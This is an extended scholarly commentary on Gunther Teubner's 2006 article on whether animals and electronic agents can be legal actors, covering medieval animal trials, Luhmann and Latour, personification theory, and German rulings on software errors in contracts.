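# Gunther Teubner's "Rights of Non-humans?" (2006): animals and electronic agents as legal actors

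## What question does the article ask?

*Rights of Non-humans?* (2006), by the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner, is about who or what can count as an actor in law and politics. Its subtitle names two candidates, electronic agents and animals. An electronic agent is a computer program that starts or answers transactions without a human reviewing each one, such as one that buys and sells shares. Teubner argues that society can make animals and programs into actors by treating certain events as their acts, much as it did with business corporations, without first having to find a mind in them.

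Teubner works on private law (contract, liability and company law) and the sociology of law at Goethe University in Frankfurt. His account of his career, *My Numerous Detours* (2024), describes how he came to build his theory of private law on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann during thirteen years at the European University Institute in Florence. Guibentif (2015), in *Theorien und Menschen im Werk von Gunther Teubner*, counts the philosopher Jacques Derrida as the other main influence, but Derrida has no part in "Rights of Non-humans?".

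The article has two English versions. The *Journal of Law and Society* published it in December 2006 (volume 33, number 4, pages 497–521). Teubner delivered it as a Max Weber Lecture on 17 January 2007 at his former institute in Florence, which published the full text as a lecture paper, Teubner (2007), *Rights of Non-humans?*. In the acknowledgements he thanks Bruno Latour, one of the two theorists he disagrees with in the article.

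### The rats of Autun

Teubner opens with a trial. As he tells it, the church court of Autun, in Burgundy, received a complaint in 1522 that rats had committed a felony by eating and wantonly destroying the district's barley. The bishop's vicar, the official who dealt with such complaints, summoned the rats to appear on a fixed day and appointed a local jurist, Barthélemy Chassenée, as their counsel. Chassenée's citations ranged from God's curse on the serpent in Eden to Virgil, Ovid and the saints who had successfully cursed slugs, eels and an orchard. But the rats won by default on a procedural point, because the court could not settle how much time they should have to appear and adjourned without naming a new date.

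Other retellings give more detail on the procedural argument. According to *When animals were put on trial*, Chassenée told the vicar that defendants could stay away if they feared for their safety, and asked how it could be just to condemn all rats, including the very young and the infirm, for the crimes of some. Times Higher Education's *Insects and animals felt the weight of medieval law* adds that the danger on the road came from cats.

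Historians dispute how well the records support stories of this kind. Teubner's version is an abridged excerpt from a 1995 article by the comparative lawyer William Ewald, who relied on two works from 1906 and 1916. Sources also differ on the date, with Szerlip's *Animal Trials* putting the complaint in 1510. The German public lawyer Steffen Augsberg, in *Der Anthropozentrismus des juristischen Personenbegriffs* (2016), notes that the legal historian Eva Schumann doubts the documentation of trials against vermin in particular. By contrast, the historian Peter Dinzelbacher told Times Higher Education that both church and secular courts were absolutely serious about trying animals. No surviving law provides for putting an animal before a judge, but there are surviving trial records and receipts for expenses. Dinzelbacher (2001) also stresses that such trials took place only in extremely unusual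 circumstances.

Schumann and Dinzelbacher may both be right. A receipt for the costs of trying a pig is good evidence that pigs were tried, but it doesn't show whether anyone ever summoned rats. Teubner, following Ewald, mentions more than two hundred well-recorded cases between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, including a dog imprisoned in Austria for a year and a he-goat banished to Siberia. His argument requires only that some courts, at some time, seriously treated some animals as defendants.

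The timing and location of the animal trials are a bigger problem for Teubner's opening pages, which describe a familiar decline in which the law once included spirits, gods, trees and animals, until science and the Enlightenment removed them. Augsberg, drawing on the historian Klaus van Eickels, points out that the trials were concentrated in northern France, legally the most advanced part of Europe north of the Alps, and that they developed alongside formal court procedure from the thirteenth century on. On that account, the rats were given a lawyer because the law was modernising. Teubner says something close to this much later in the article, where he ties the number of non-human actors to changes in how society is organised and denies that it follows the progress of science. This later statement fits the history better than his opening does.

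### Only people act

The trial looks absurd today because of what social scientists call methodological individualism, the rule that an explanation of anything social must come down to what individual people choose and do. An individualist reads "the company broke its promise" as shorthand for a longer story about particular managers, workers and investors, and holds that the longer story leaves nothing out.

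Teubner is mainly interested in how lawyers influenced by economics apply this rule. The law has long treated the corporation as a legal person, with rights and duties in its own name. Legal economists regard this as an analogy or abbreviation, or at best a fiction that lawyers could do without. They replace it with the "nexus" model, in which a firm is a bundle of contracts among individuals and there is no separate entity that acts. For this model Teubner cites the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz and the lawyers Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel.

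Being strict about who can act has some merit, because it discourages people from hiding behind "the company" or "the state" when a particular person made the decision. It also makes the corporation the test case for what follows. Rats and computer programs have no chance of counting as actors if even Siemens or Toyota acts only in a manner of speaking. But if a corporation really does act, an actor need not be human.

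Teubner thinks two developments have shaken the individualist position, one of which is the ecological movement. In 1972 the American lawyer Christopher Stone asked in the title of an article whether trees should have standing (the right to bring a case to court), and campaigners have since proposed one candidate after another. Teubner lists them in order of difficulty, from environmental associations to future generations, animal species, plants and landscapes, and ends by asking about languages and cultures. He also writes that constitutional rights increasingly extend to animals. This overstates the German example in his footnote, a "state objective" of animal protection, which directs public authorities to protect animals but gives no animal a right of its own. Teubner himself reports that many authors regard it as merely symbolic.

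The other development is information technology. Computer programs had begun to make transactions that no human had looked at, and lawyers had to ask whose acts these were.

Teubner first frames his question as a choice among three readings of what is going on. On the anthropocentric reading, the "new actors" are just groups of people who sympathise with animals or machines and want the courts to hear them. On the ecocentric reading, society is widening its communication to take account of outside processes that run by their own logic. On the third, law and politics are connecting themselves directly to living or self-running processes, which would then steer the making of rules. Teubner does not return to these labels. His later argument is closest to the ecocentric reading, but with a large reservation, taken from Luhmann, about how much of an animal or a program can ever get into a legal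 proceeding.

### Luhmann: a firm is a chain of messages

Luhmann held that society consists of communications, and that people are not parts of it. He defined a communication as an event that combines information, utterance and understanding. Suppose a buyer emails a wholesaler to ask for forty crates by Friday. The forty crates are the information, and sending the email is the utterance. The communication is complete once someone at the wholesaler's takes the email as an order, even if that person misreads the number. The wholesaler can also learn from a puddle on the warehouse floor that the roof leaks, but the puddle is not a communication because nobody takes it to be uttering anything.

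One communication prompts another, as when an order leads to a confirmation, then an invoice and perhaps a complaint. Luhmann calls such a chain a social system when it keeps itself going by its own criteria. The law, the economy and a single organisation are all social systems. For Teubner, the elements of the legal system are legal acts, above all judgments, statutes and contracts, whereas most lawyers would say they are norms. The system is closed in the sense that only another legal act can continue the chain. A biologist's report on a poisoned river changes nothing in law until a court or a parliament restates it in the law's own terms.

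A closed system can still be affected by its surroundings. Luhmann calls the lasting link between the two structural coupling. People's minds are the clearest example. A contract negotiation consists only of what people say or write, not what they think, yet it would stop if they stopped paying attention. Thought and communication keep disturbing each other but remain separate. In this theory, then, even human beings reach the law only from outside, like animals and programs.

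Teubner sums up Luhmann's view of what a firm is as "talk incorporated". Earlier theorists had looked for the firm's substance in a real group personality, a shared conscience or pooled resources. For Luhmann, a collective actor is a series of messages that meets two conditions. First, it has to communicate about itself and so produce a description of itself, which a firm does through its articles, its board minutes and its rules about who may sign for what. Second, particular events have to count as acts of the actor described. When the purchasing manager signs an order, the signature counts as the firm's act, so the firm still owes the money even if the manager resigns the next day.

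The system in which the actor appears does the attributing. Markets make firms into actors because buyers, sellers and lenders deal with "the firm" and hold it to its past conduct. Without that treatment, Teubner concedes, a firm would be only individual contracts. Similarly, the international system of war and peace deals only with entities that can communicate as organised units, so ethnic and territorial groups must take on the form of a state to take part. The rest of the article depends on Teubner's next claim, that individual human beings also become actors through attribution. A person has a body and a mind regardless, but whether a movement of that body counts as a purchase, a vote or a crime depends on how others treat it.

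Teubner asks which social system makes an entity an actor, and under what conditions. The older question was which properties an entity must have to be an actor, such as a soul, reason or empathy.

An individualist can still point out that human beings wrote every one of those messages, and that human beings follow the rule that the manager's signature binds the firm. Teubner answers that collective actors form strategies and preferences that do not reduce to those of their members, managers or owners, though he admits in a footnote that this is controversial. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Teubner has the better case on who owes the money after everyone involved has left, because we cannot settle that without mentioning the firm. But he mostly asserts, rather than shows, that an individualist account cannot explain what caused the firm's decisions.

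### Latour, and the three theses

Luhmann allowed two kinds of actor, human beings and social systems. A herd of cows or a computer program is neither, so Teubner turns to Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, who called his own project political ecology. Latour objected to a division of labour in which scientists speak for nature and politicians speak for people. He argued that regulations, equipment, consumers, calves and pigs depend on one another in ways that nobody fully understands, and that politics should experiment openly with how they might live together. In *Politics of Nature* (2004) he proposed something like an admission procedure to a single body, which he called the collective. Candidates, human or not, are presented and publicly debated, and a separate formal decision then admits those that can coexist peacefully with the existing members and rejects the rest.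 Non-human candidates enter either as "actants", which make a difference to others without being credited with a human mind, or in association with people, as "hybrids".

Teubner states his position in three theses, each defined by how it differs from the views of these two men. The first, which applies to both, is that treating a non-human as a person is a way of coping with uncertainty about what it is. People stop asking only what causes its behaviour and begin to deal with it as a counterpart that might act one way or another.

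Teubner argues, against Luhmann, that there is no compelling reason to personify only humans and social systems. He claims that people already personify other non-humans and that they must do so in future. Examples from contract law or animal protection can support the first claim, but the second is a political judgement. Teubner bases it on the ecological crisis, which has made the consequences of political choices so uncertain that he thinks the experiment is worth making.

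Teubner argues that law, politics, the economy and science each admit actors by their own criteria, whereas Latour envisages a single collective with one procedure for admitting them. On Teubner's view, an entity may count as an actor in one of these systems but not in another. A trading program, for example, could be an actor on the stock exchange but have no standing in parliament.

Teubner defines a legal actor in the article's first footnote. An entity becomes an actor when others attribute communicative events to it as "its" acts and attribute rights to it. If a representative acts on its behalf, the actor is the entity and not the representative. Teubner is replying to the objection that no court has ever given a tree standing, and that a tree does not become an actor when an association goes to court on its behalf. He says that this depends on the definition. His definition deals with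 the point about representation, since companies also act only through others, but court records would be needed to show whether any court has in fact attributed acts and rights to a tree.

If the story is true, the rats of Autun pass the test. They had a right to proper notice and to counsel, and their failure to appear counted as conduct that someone had to justify. Szerlip writes that absence was powerful evidence of guilt under canon law, but Chassenée, their counsel, offered the court another explanation for it. Although he did all the talking, the rats were still the party to the case under Teubner's definition.

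In 2006 Teubner also published a German companion article, "Elektronische Agenten und große Menschenaffen" ("Electronic Agents and Great Apes"), in the *Zeitschrift für Rechtssoziologie*, volume 27, pages 5–30. His *List of Publications* (2012) identifies it as the German version of the English article and includes a modified version in a Zürich essay collection, dated 2008 in the list but 2007 by Augsberg. The wording sometimes differs between versions. In the English text, Teubner describes the law as granting status to non-humans "via the construct of the juridical person", while in the Zürich version, as Augsberg quotes it, he reserves full legal personality for the extreme case. Augsberg thought the piece profound and, ten years on, comparatively little read.

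The English article never mentions great apes, though the German title may lead readers to expect a discussion of the Great Ape Project, the campaign that the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer launched in 1993 to win basic rights for chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Nor does it argue from apes' intelligence or capacity to suffer, the usual grounds for giving them rights. On Teubner's definition, such facts could help explain why people find it easy to treat an ape as someone, but an ape would become a legal actor only when a court or legislature made it one.

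## How does treating something as a person make it an actor?

If an ape becomes a legal actor only when a court or legislature makes it one, Teubner has to explain why anyone would treat an ape, a rat or a program as a person. He reviews the usual explanations. Economists point to cheaper contracting among many parties, sociologists to the advantages of pooling resources, and lawyers to the "legal immortality" of a church or company that outlives its members. He accepts all of these but stresses that personification also lets people act when they don't understand what they are dealing with.

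Suppose a walker meets a strange dog on a narrow path. The walker could try to work out what would cause the dog to bite, which would require knowing a lot about its upbringing and when it last ate. Or the walker could hold out a hand, see what the dog does, and respond to that. This doesn't make the dog more predictable, but it gives the walker a way to proceed. In Teubner's terms, a relation between a subject and an object has become one between "Ego" and "Alter", sociologists' names for oneself and the other party, and Ego now asks how Alter will respond instead of what will cause its behavior.

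Teubner adds that treating something as a person is only one of many ways to reduce uncertainty, and that it works only under certain conditions. For example, a programmer who wants to know why a program crashed will learn more by reading the code than by treating the program as a person.

### Three presumptions and a chess computer

Personification usually involves three presumptions, which Teubner also calls fictions. He gives only one sentence to the example of playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it illustrates well what each presumption adds.

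The first presumption is that the machine is a black box. The player stops trying to follow its calculations and watches only how it reacts, perhaps trying an odd opening to see what it does. This is not yet personification, since people treat an unreliable boiler the same way.

The second presumption is double contingency, which Teubner calls the more dramatic one. In double contingency, each of two parties could act otherwise and chooses in view of what the other may do. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Edward Shils introduced the idea in 1951. In an illustration quoted by the sociologist Florian Muhle in *Robots as addressable non-persons* (2024), they contrast food with a mother or a friend, because food has no expectations about the person who is going to eat it. Luhmann developed the idea further. As Muhle explains in *Are you human?* (2016), each side takes the other to be free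 but not random, and expects the other to have expectations too. At the chessboard, the player wonders why the machine has left its bishop undefended and whether it "wants" her to take it. Even if the program fixes every move in advance, she still has to plan as though it were choosing.

The third presumption is addressability, meaning that the entity can be spoken to, can understand and can answer. Teubner includes in this freedom of choice, the ability to reflect, a view of the world and even empathy. A chess player who suspects Deep Blue of gloating makes this presumption, as does one who offers it a draw, because accepting an offer requires understanding it. With a machine like Deep Blue, the human operators would have to respond to the offer. Exchanging moves with the machine does not require the presumption.

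Muhle's 2024 article describes something close to a field test. His project filmed 203 encounters between visitors to a computer museum and Nadine, a humanoid robot that sits behind a desk and can hold a simple conversation. All but 19 led to some verbal exchange. Muhle analyses the first 33 seconds of one encounter. Nadine raises its head and waves, and a man walks towards it, smiling and nodding. Then the robot freezes, still looking at the place where he was before. He stops smiling and reads the sign on the desk. When a woman joins him, he tells her quietly that he doesn't know what to ask.

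Teubner had predicted this kind of embarrassment. He writes that personification replaces uncertainty about causes with uncertainty about "what questions one should ask the other". One encounter can't show how common the reaction is, and the museum's sign on the desk, which read "Talk to me!", had invited visitors to treat the robot as a partner. Still, the case suggests that Teubner's third presumption combines too much, because people can apparently presume that a thing will understand and answer without also crediting it with empathy or a view of the world. Muhle describes Nadine as an "addressable non-person" because the man assumed that it could understand a question but did not therefore take it for a person.

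### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed something similar in 1987, which he called the "intentional stance". Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given them. A chess player who takes it towards Deep Blue assumes that the machine wants to win and prepares for its best move.

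Teubner acknowledges in a footnote that Dennett reaches a similar result from a different theory. He says Dennett is concerned with predicting rational action, whereas personification is about how people orient their own action, rational or otherwise. This difference matters because a stance meant for prediction has failed if its predictions keep going wrong, while personification in Teubner's sense can survive a long run of bad predictions, provided that people can keep deciding what to do next. The court at Autun, for example, wrongly predicted that the rats would turn up, but it could still argue about their absence.

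Teubner's theory implies another difference that his footnote leaves out. One person can take Dennett's stance in private, but for Teubner only a social system can make something an actor. A trader who secretly thinks of a program as a rival therefore does not change the program's status in the market. Muhle similarly thinks that sociologists who study non-humans by asking people how they see them risk confusing private interpretations with what happens in communication.

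### Why Luhmann stops at people and organisations

Luhmann also used double contingency, but he did not extend personification to animals or machines. Teubner explains this by what a social system requires before treating something as a person. The system must assume that the bearer of the name can understand, and that this person assumes the same about its partners. It must also have become sensitive to what the person contributes. For instance, a court that summons a company over an unpaid fine assumes that the company will understand the summons and will expect the court to understand its reply, and the court has procedures by which the reply can change the outcome. Companies meet these conditions easily because they already consist of communications.

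Teubner reports Luhmann's view that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols but does not form meaning. He also gives a historical reason why rats and computers are not treated as persons: organisations have been so successful at acting collectively that personifying them came to look respectable, while personifying rats or computers lost credibility. That reason can stop applying when circumstances change, and Teubner thinks the ecological crisis has changed them.

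Scholars disagree about whether Luhmann's theory requires him to stop there. *Mutual Redundancies in Inter-human Communication Systems* (2013) treats double contingency as specific to encounters between humans. On Muhle's more liberal reading of Luhmann, Ego and Alter need not be human individuals as long as each treats the other as a person, and a "person" is a bundle of expectations without a body. Andreas Höntsch, in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation*, objects that double contingency needs two self-referential systems, meaning parties that each relate what happens to themselves, and that a computer is not such a system.

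The main question is whether Ego only has to presume that Alter is choosing, or whether Alter must also presume something itself. Teubner thinks Ego's presumption is enough. Luhmann's conditions, as Teubner reports them, support this view because they are also about what a system presupposes. But Teubner concedes that social systems need "credible indicators" before they presuppose that Alter is choosing, and he doesn't think they will find any for trees and computers.

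### Actants

Latour offers Teubner two ways around this obstacle. One is to lower the requirements, so that an actant need not understand, reflect or communicate. Teubner requires only double contingency and what Latour calls "recalcitrance", a resistance that existing scientific knowledge cannot overcome. Questions about a recalcitrant thing produce controversy instead of the yes or no people had hoped for. Teubner compares actants to the anomalies described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, observations that don't fit the accepted theory. Until a better theory arrives, people can treat the recalcitrant thing as though it had alternatives, and experiment with it. Deep Blue is an example, and Teubner thinks the same minimum is enough for a contract with a machine.

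An obvious worry is that the requirements are now so low that anything meets them. The legal sociologist Alfons Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, relays an objection of this kind from Muhle, who holds that actor-network theory, which Latour helped to found, leaves its concept of an actor empty. In other articles, Muhle explains that the theory defines an actor as anything that acts or to which others grant activity, so a scallop or a door-closer can be an actor in the same way as a fisherman or a scientist. Researchers who use the theory are also supposed to describe humans and non-humans in the same vocabulary. Muhle agrees that this approach no longer restricts the social world to humans, but he finds in it no sharp criterion for distinguishing social relations from other relations. A researcher who follows the rule can see how people and things are entangled,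 but will miss the distinctions that people themselves make between them.

Muhle's objection is stronger against Latour than against Teubner. Teubner quotes with approval Latour's minimal requirement, that actors "modify other actors" in a series of trials, and a door-closer meets it. But Teubner also requires double contingency, a stricter criterion that Muhle himself recommends. A door-closer fails this test, because nobody walking through a doorway wonders how the door-closer will decide to respond to what they do. Teubner presents his stripped-down actant as Latour's idea, but double contingency, which answers Muhle's objection, comes from Parsons and Luhmann.

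Latour seems ready to treat all kinds of natural objects as actants, but Teubner thinks interaction succeeds only with things to which people can ascribe a capacity for "proto-meaning", a rudimentary form of meaning. In practice, he limits these to adaptable software and domesticated animals.

To some extent, this brings back the inner properties that Teubner had rejected. His wording leaves him a defence, since people still have to *ascribe* the capacity. But then he has to explain why they can ascribe it to a sheepdog and not to a glacier. The natural explanation is that a sheepdog adjusts its behaviour to what people do, which is a fact about the sheepdog itself.

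The argument holds if we separate two questions that Teubner runs together. Attribution settles whether something counts as an actor, while the thing's behaviour affects whether people gain anything by treating it as one. This reading goes beyond what Teubner says. The property it brings back into the argument is responsiveness, which anyone can observe without settling whether the thing has a mind.

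Muhle would probably remain suspicious, because Teubner borrows the sociologist Werner Rammert's scale of agency, which runs from causation through contingency to intentionality. According to Bora, Muhle objects that theories that divide agency into degrees rely, with little concealment, on what things are in themselves. He makes a similar complaint in his 2016 article about a model by Rammert and fellow sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. Teubner does add, however, that each social system decides for itself how much agency it requires.

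### Hybrids

Latour's other device is the hybrid, an association of humans and non-humans that acts as a unit. Many settings require abilities that an actant lacks on its own. A river can behave unpredictably, but it can't give evidence to a parliamentary committee. In a hybrid, the non-human contributes its recalcitrance and the people contribute their ability to talk, negotiate and sign. Deep Blue and the operators who answer draw offers for it would together be a small example.

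Teubner raises the "nagging question" of whether this just brings back human actors, since the people in a hybrid perform all its visible actions. He answers by comparing the hybrid to a corporation, whose managers do all its talking but act for it and not for themselves. He argues that the human members of a hybrid likewise act for the association. The humans and non-humans constantly disturb each other, until the hybrid has preferences, needs and political interests that differ from those its human members would have on their own. Those members may still pursue their own ends, as managers do. Teubner thinks the law can use similar remedies in both cases, such as formal duties for directors, limits on what they may do in the corporation's name, and the test in class actions of whether the person suing really represents the group.

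The reply is right that humans can be the only ones speaking without being the only ones acting; otherwise, no company would ever act. It is weaker on what makes the hybrid a unit. Influence isn't enough, since the weather strongly influences farmers, but a farmer and the weather do not form an actor. Luhmann's answer for the firm was that it describes itself and others attribute acts to it. Teubner needs to show that hybrids do something similar, but he mostly asserts that they develop their own view of the world. His example is complex electronic contracting "without any participation of human contract parties", which shows that programs have influence but is an odd example of people and programs acting together.

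The comparison with managers also has a weakness that Teubner doesn't discuss. Unlike a corporation, which can instruct and dismiss its managers through its board, a whale can't instruct or dismiss the association that speaks for it. It would help if a court tested whether the association was representative, but then other humans would be judging whether the association had understood the whale.

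### Prayer, and when an exchange counts as communication

Teubner also asks whether people in a hybrid who talk to an animal or a program as if it were a person are taking part in communication or only talking to themselves. He compares this to prayer, the most famous borderline case, which Luhmann discussed in a 1987 essay. People who pray treat God as a partner, and the communication continues whatever God's "reality status" may be.

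The theory can easily account for people addressing a non-human, but it is harder to account for the non-human communicating with them. Teubner uses Luhmann's three-part definition of communication as a test. An event counts as the non-human's contribution if the participants understand it as an utterance that conveys information, and if the exchange can continue from there. For example, when a dog barks at the back door, its owner takes the bark as a request and opens the door. Teubner says that a genuine but asymmetric social system has emerged if the exchange passes this test.

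Muhle's 2016 article gives an example from the virtual world Second Life, where newcomers sometimes asked the volunteers helping them, "Are you human?" By asking, the newcomer treats the other party as able to understand and answer before knowing what it is.

The sociologist Elena Esposito starts from a case that Luhmann had treated as marginal, in which someone mistakes an involuntary hand movement for a greeting. If that is communication, she argues, a user can communicate with a machine even though the machine doesn't communicate with the user. Höntsch, who reports her argument, rejects the conclusion. In his view, networked computers produce information that no one can trace to an utterance, so they offer an alternative to communication. His objection is plausible for search results, which few people read as somebody's remark, but less convincing for a program that haggles over a price,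 because the person haggling treats each new figure as an offer. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), on large language models, supports Esposito's position but maintains that the difference between human and artificial participants remains real.

Teubner says that actants need no ability to communicate, yet in his test the exchange with them rests on the fiction that they have one. The two statements are compatible only because addressability plays a different role in hybrids than it does for companies. A company must support its addressability with evidence to qualify as an actor, whereas the participants in a hybrid may pretend that an actant is addressable for as long as the exchange continues. This pretence excludes very little. People have read answers in the flight of birds, which the article's opening pages include among the things to which older legal cultures presupposed communication.

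### The mask

Teubner's account of the "person" suggests a further condition for being an actor, which is having a name to which society attributes acts. He draws on the Latin *persona*, a mask, and *personare*, to sound through. Society in Luhmann's sense can contain only this mask, not a human, an animal or a machine. This applies to human beings as much as to companies. *The Legal Person and Its Other* recounts that the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch had already described all persons, including physical ones, as creations of the legal order. According to the same essay, Teubner and the economist Michael Hutter describe both human individuals and corporations as "semantic fictions".

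In "Rights of Non-humans?" Teubner is more careful and says that these masks "are not just fictions". Each marks a point of structural coupling, where communication and something outside it can disturb each other. When a court sends a company an order, real people search its files, and the court receives what they find as the company's answer. Over time the mask also acquires what Teubner calls a biography, a record of past dealings from which both sides can learn.

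Teubner never compares this condition with the prayer test, though the two give different results. Prayer counts as communication whether or not anyone is listening. A mask is more than a fiction only if something real stands behind it and the disturbance runs in both directions. A sheepdog or a trading program fits this condition well, because what people do to it changes what it does next. The rats of Autun are a weaker case, because although they disturbed the court by eating the barley and the court made them a party to the case, there is no sign that the summons affected them.

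## Why do animals and electronic agents end up with different legal roles?

People were making bargains with machines long before anyone proposed giving programs rights. Contract law traditionally requires a "meeting of minds", in which two parties each intend to bind themselves, and a ticket machine has no mind. Teubner describes four ways in which German lawyers have nevertheless held people to such bargains.

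### Contracts with machines

Suppose a passenger rides a tram where only a machine sells tickets, then refuses to pay, saying she never agreed to anything. Under the doctrine of de facto contract, which Günter Haupt put forward in 1941, she owes the fare whatever she intended, because she used a service offered to everyone on standard terms. Another jurist called this doctrine the "nuclear bomb of legal thought", and most German lawyers prefer to rely on unjust enrichment. On that view there may be no contract, but she has gained a ride and must pay what it costs. Others appeal to good faith and disregard her denial because her conduct contradicts it. The remaining approach treats the machine and the tram company as a single party, so whatever the machine does counts as the company's act.

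Teubner reads all four theories as versions of one solution. He argues that each reduces the mental states contract law expects of a party to the bare fact of the transaction, some less openly than others. He is right about the result, since the passenger pays under every theory. But in the tram case the missing intention is the passenger's, and the good-faith rule overrides what a human being said. A court that relies on unjust enrichment doesn't need to find a contract with anybody. Only attribution to the owner deals with the machine's side of the bargain, and it does so by treating the machine's acts as the company's.

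The problem is harder when computers act on both sides, because nobody may have been thinking about the deal. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute for American states, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. If a retailer's stock program orders 500 lamps from a wholesaler's sales program, the retailer can't get out of the order by proving that no employee knew about it. Canada's uniform act has a similar rule.

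Teubner thinks this leaves lawyers with a dilemma. Either they accept that a program can have intentions in whatever sense a corporation can, or they deny it because a program cannot process meaning apart from its instructions. Denying it becomes awkward once programs learn from experience and send offers that nobody at the firm foresaw, because the firm is still bound even though nobody there had the intention that supposedly binds it. Teubner concedes in a footnote that computers are not parties to these contracts. He asks whether they are agents in the legal sense, which means making contracts on behalf of someone else, the principal.

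Whether the law treats a program as property or as something like a human agent affects who pays when something goes wrong. Teubner explains that if the program is merely the owner's property, its malfunction is the owner's own miscalculation and the owner stays bound by the contract. If it resembles a human agent, lawyers must decide what it would mean for a program to be mistaken. He suggests that a program can be mistaken at least where one program handles the contract terms and another handles the facts, presumably because the two can then fail to match.

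Scholars also disagree about who is liable when a faulty program causes damage. Some treat computer errors as accidents for which the owner owes nothing. Others regard the program as a tool and hold its operator strictly liable, which is harsher than the rule for human assistants. Teubner is most interested in a proposal to judge a program by how well its type should normally perform, much as courts ask what a careful employee would have done. He developed his own liability scheme later, in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018).

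### Two software errors in the German courts

Teubner cites two rulings of Germany's Federal Court of Justice as contradictory. According to his footnote, a party cannot rescind (undo) a contract over a software miscalculation but can do so over a software error in transmission. He adds, citing the law professor Gerald Spindler, that the reason for the distinction is not evident.

In the 1998 calculation case, as Fleischer (2001) recounts in *Der Kalkulationsirrtum*, a bidder for a public joinery contract left out the costs of transport and assembly. He noticed the mistake after the authority had opened the bids, and he asked it to disregard his. The authority awarded him the job anyway at his price of 305,000 marks, when the other bids ranged from 312,000 to 476,000. He refused to do the work, and the court held him liable in principle for damages. It reasoned that a client need not search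 bids for arithmetical mistakes, except perhaps where a mistake is glaring.

Fleischer's account doesn't mention software. But in Rüfner's classroom version of the case, in *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I*, the bidder blames a computer error for the missing costs, so the computer probably came in as the bidder's excuse. The computer made no difference to the rule, since Germany's highest court had already refused in 1903 to release a seller from an arithmetical mistake.

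The transmission case, from January 2005, concerned a notebook computer (Ackermann 2013). An employee set the price at 2,650 euros and entered it in the seller's stock system. Software then copied it to the website, where it appeared as 245 euros. A customer ordered at that price. The seller's system automatically sent a confirmation and then a message that the shipping department was processing the order. A few days later the notebook arrived with an invoice for 245 euros. The court held that the second message had accepted the customer's offer, but it let the seller rescind because it treated the software error in the price like a typing error by the employee.

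The two rulings are easier to reconcile than Teubner suggests. The joiner bid the figure he meant to bid, though his reasons for it were faulty. The notebook seller had decided on one figure and the software published another. German law generally lets people undo a declaration if they slipped in expressing their decision, but not if the reasoning behind the decision was wrong, and the court applied that distinction to software as it would to people. A 2009 ruling that Ackermann also discusses confirms this. People preparing certificates on the gold price entered a ratio of 1, which was right for silver, instead of 0.1. The court refused rescission because they had typed the number they meant to.

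Ackermann finds a deeper problem in the notebook case. Rescission requires a mistake at the moment of acceptance, but the ordering system sent the acceptance automatically, and whoever ran it probably had no idea of the price. The court dealt with this by holding that the earlier error "continued to have effect". Ackermann thinks the court actually attributed the price-setter's mistake to the seller without noticing. He defends the result, arguing that a business that divides up the work of making a contract should be neither better nor worse off than a person who does it all alone.

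The court's reasoning supports Teubner's theory more than the supposed contradiction does. The "seller's mistake" existed in nobody's mind when the seller accepted. The court put it together from an employee's decision, a software fault and an automatic email. But the court still needed the employee's figure of 2,650 euros. If a pricing program had chosen the price, there might have been no human decision to compare with the 245 euros on the screen, and a court would struggle to say whether that figure was garbled in transmission or badly calculated. The distinction is hard to apply even to people's mistakes. In a tender dispute before the OLG Stuttgart (2024), a regional appeal court, the parties were still arguing over which kind of mistake a bidder had made.

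### Animals in one paragraph

Teubner spends about three pages on contracts with machines but covers ecological changes in the law mostly in a single paragraph, which lists signs that the law is "preparing again to create a new breed of actors". Constitutions include ecological rights, and animal rights are gradually becoming a matter of law. Lawyers who used to speak of protecting nature now speak of its rights. Environmental associations are slowly gaining standing, and the law increasingly recognises damage to nature even where no individual has suffered a loss. Teubner concludes that "Trees do have standing", but he names no case that a tree or an animal won.

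Some of these developments go much further than others. Teubner's definition requires an actor to have both rights and acts, and it is fairly easy to argue that animals already have rights. In *When Is it Right to Speak of Animal Rights?*, McConnell (2024) starts from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's view that every legal duty corresponds to somebody's right. On this view, a law against cruelty gives animals a right not to suffer cruelty, and so arguably a form of legal personality. The animal-rights lawyer Gary Francione objects that if an animal remains property, a ban on "unnecessary" suffering gives it little more than a right to efficient slaughter. McConnell replies that this objection concerns the content of the right, not its form.

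Even if we side with McConnell, a cow protected by a cruelty law has not done anything that the law recognises as her act. That changes only if a court lets an association sue in the animal's name and treats the claim as the animal's own. Standing is therefore the most important item on Teubner's list, and he singles out access to justice as the way new interests enter the legal process. Most of the other items could exist in a legal system where no animal is an actor. The German civil code leaves the matter open in a provision that Augsberg calls decidedly undecided. Under this provision, animals are not things, but the rules for things apply to them unless another law provides otherwise.

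The article also owes more to the ecological movement than to campaigners for animal rights. Teubner's example of who now gets a hearing in law is "animal species represented by ecological groups". The interests of a species can conflict with those of its members. An ecological group might support shooting deer to save a forest, or killing introduced rats to save a rare seabird, while an animal rights campaigner would defend the individual deer and rats. Teubner doesn't say which of the two a court should accept as the animals' representative.

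### One entity, several tests

Software and animals also differ in where they count as actors. Teubner argues that each social system has its own way of proposing candidates for actor status and selecting among them. He reads Latour as wavering between leaving this decision to a separate ecological discourse, alongside those of law and the economy, and leaving it to a single collective to which scientists, politicians and other professions each contribute. Teubner sees little evidence for the first and thinks the second even less realistic.

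Teubner's best evidence is about humans and organisations. Social movements are powerful in politics but have no legal personality, and so no rights, duties or liability as movements. Trade unions were in the same position at the start of the twentieth century, while the corporations they bargained with were full legal persons. Some economists deny that a firm acts at all, yet courts grant firms constitutional rights.

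Teubner argues that each social system needs different information about its actors. Markets depend on actors' preferences, which a trading program can supply by bidding, while law depends on their legally protected interests, which an association can plead on behalf of a species. He expects software to succeed in some markets and perhaps in the courtroom, but probably to fail in politics, and even more so in morality and religion.

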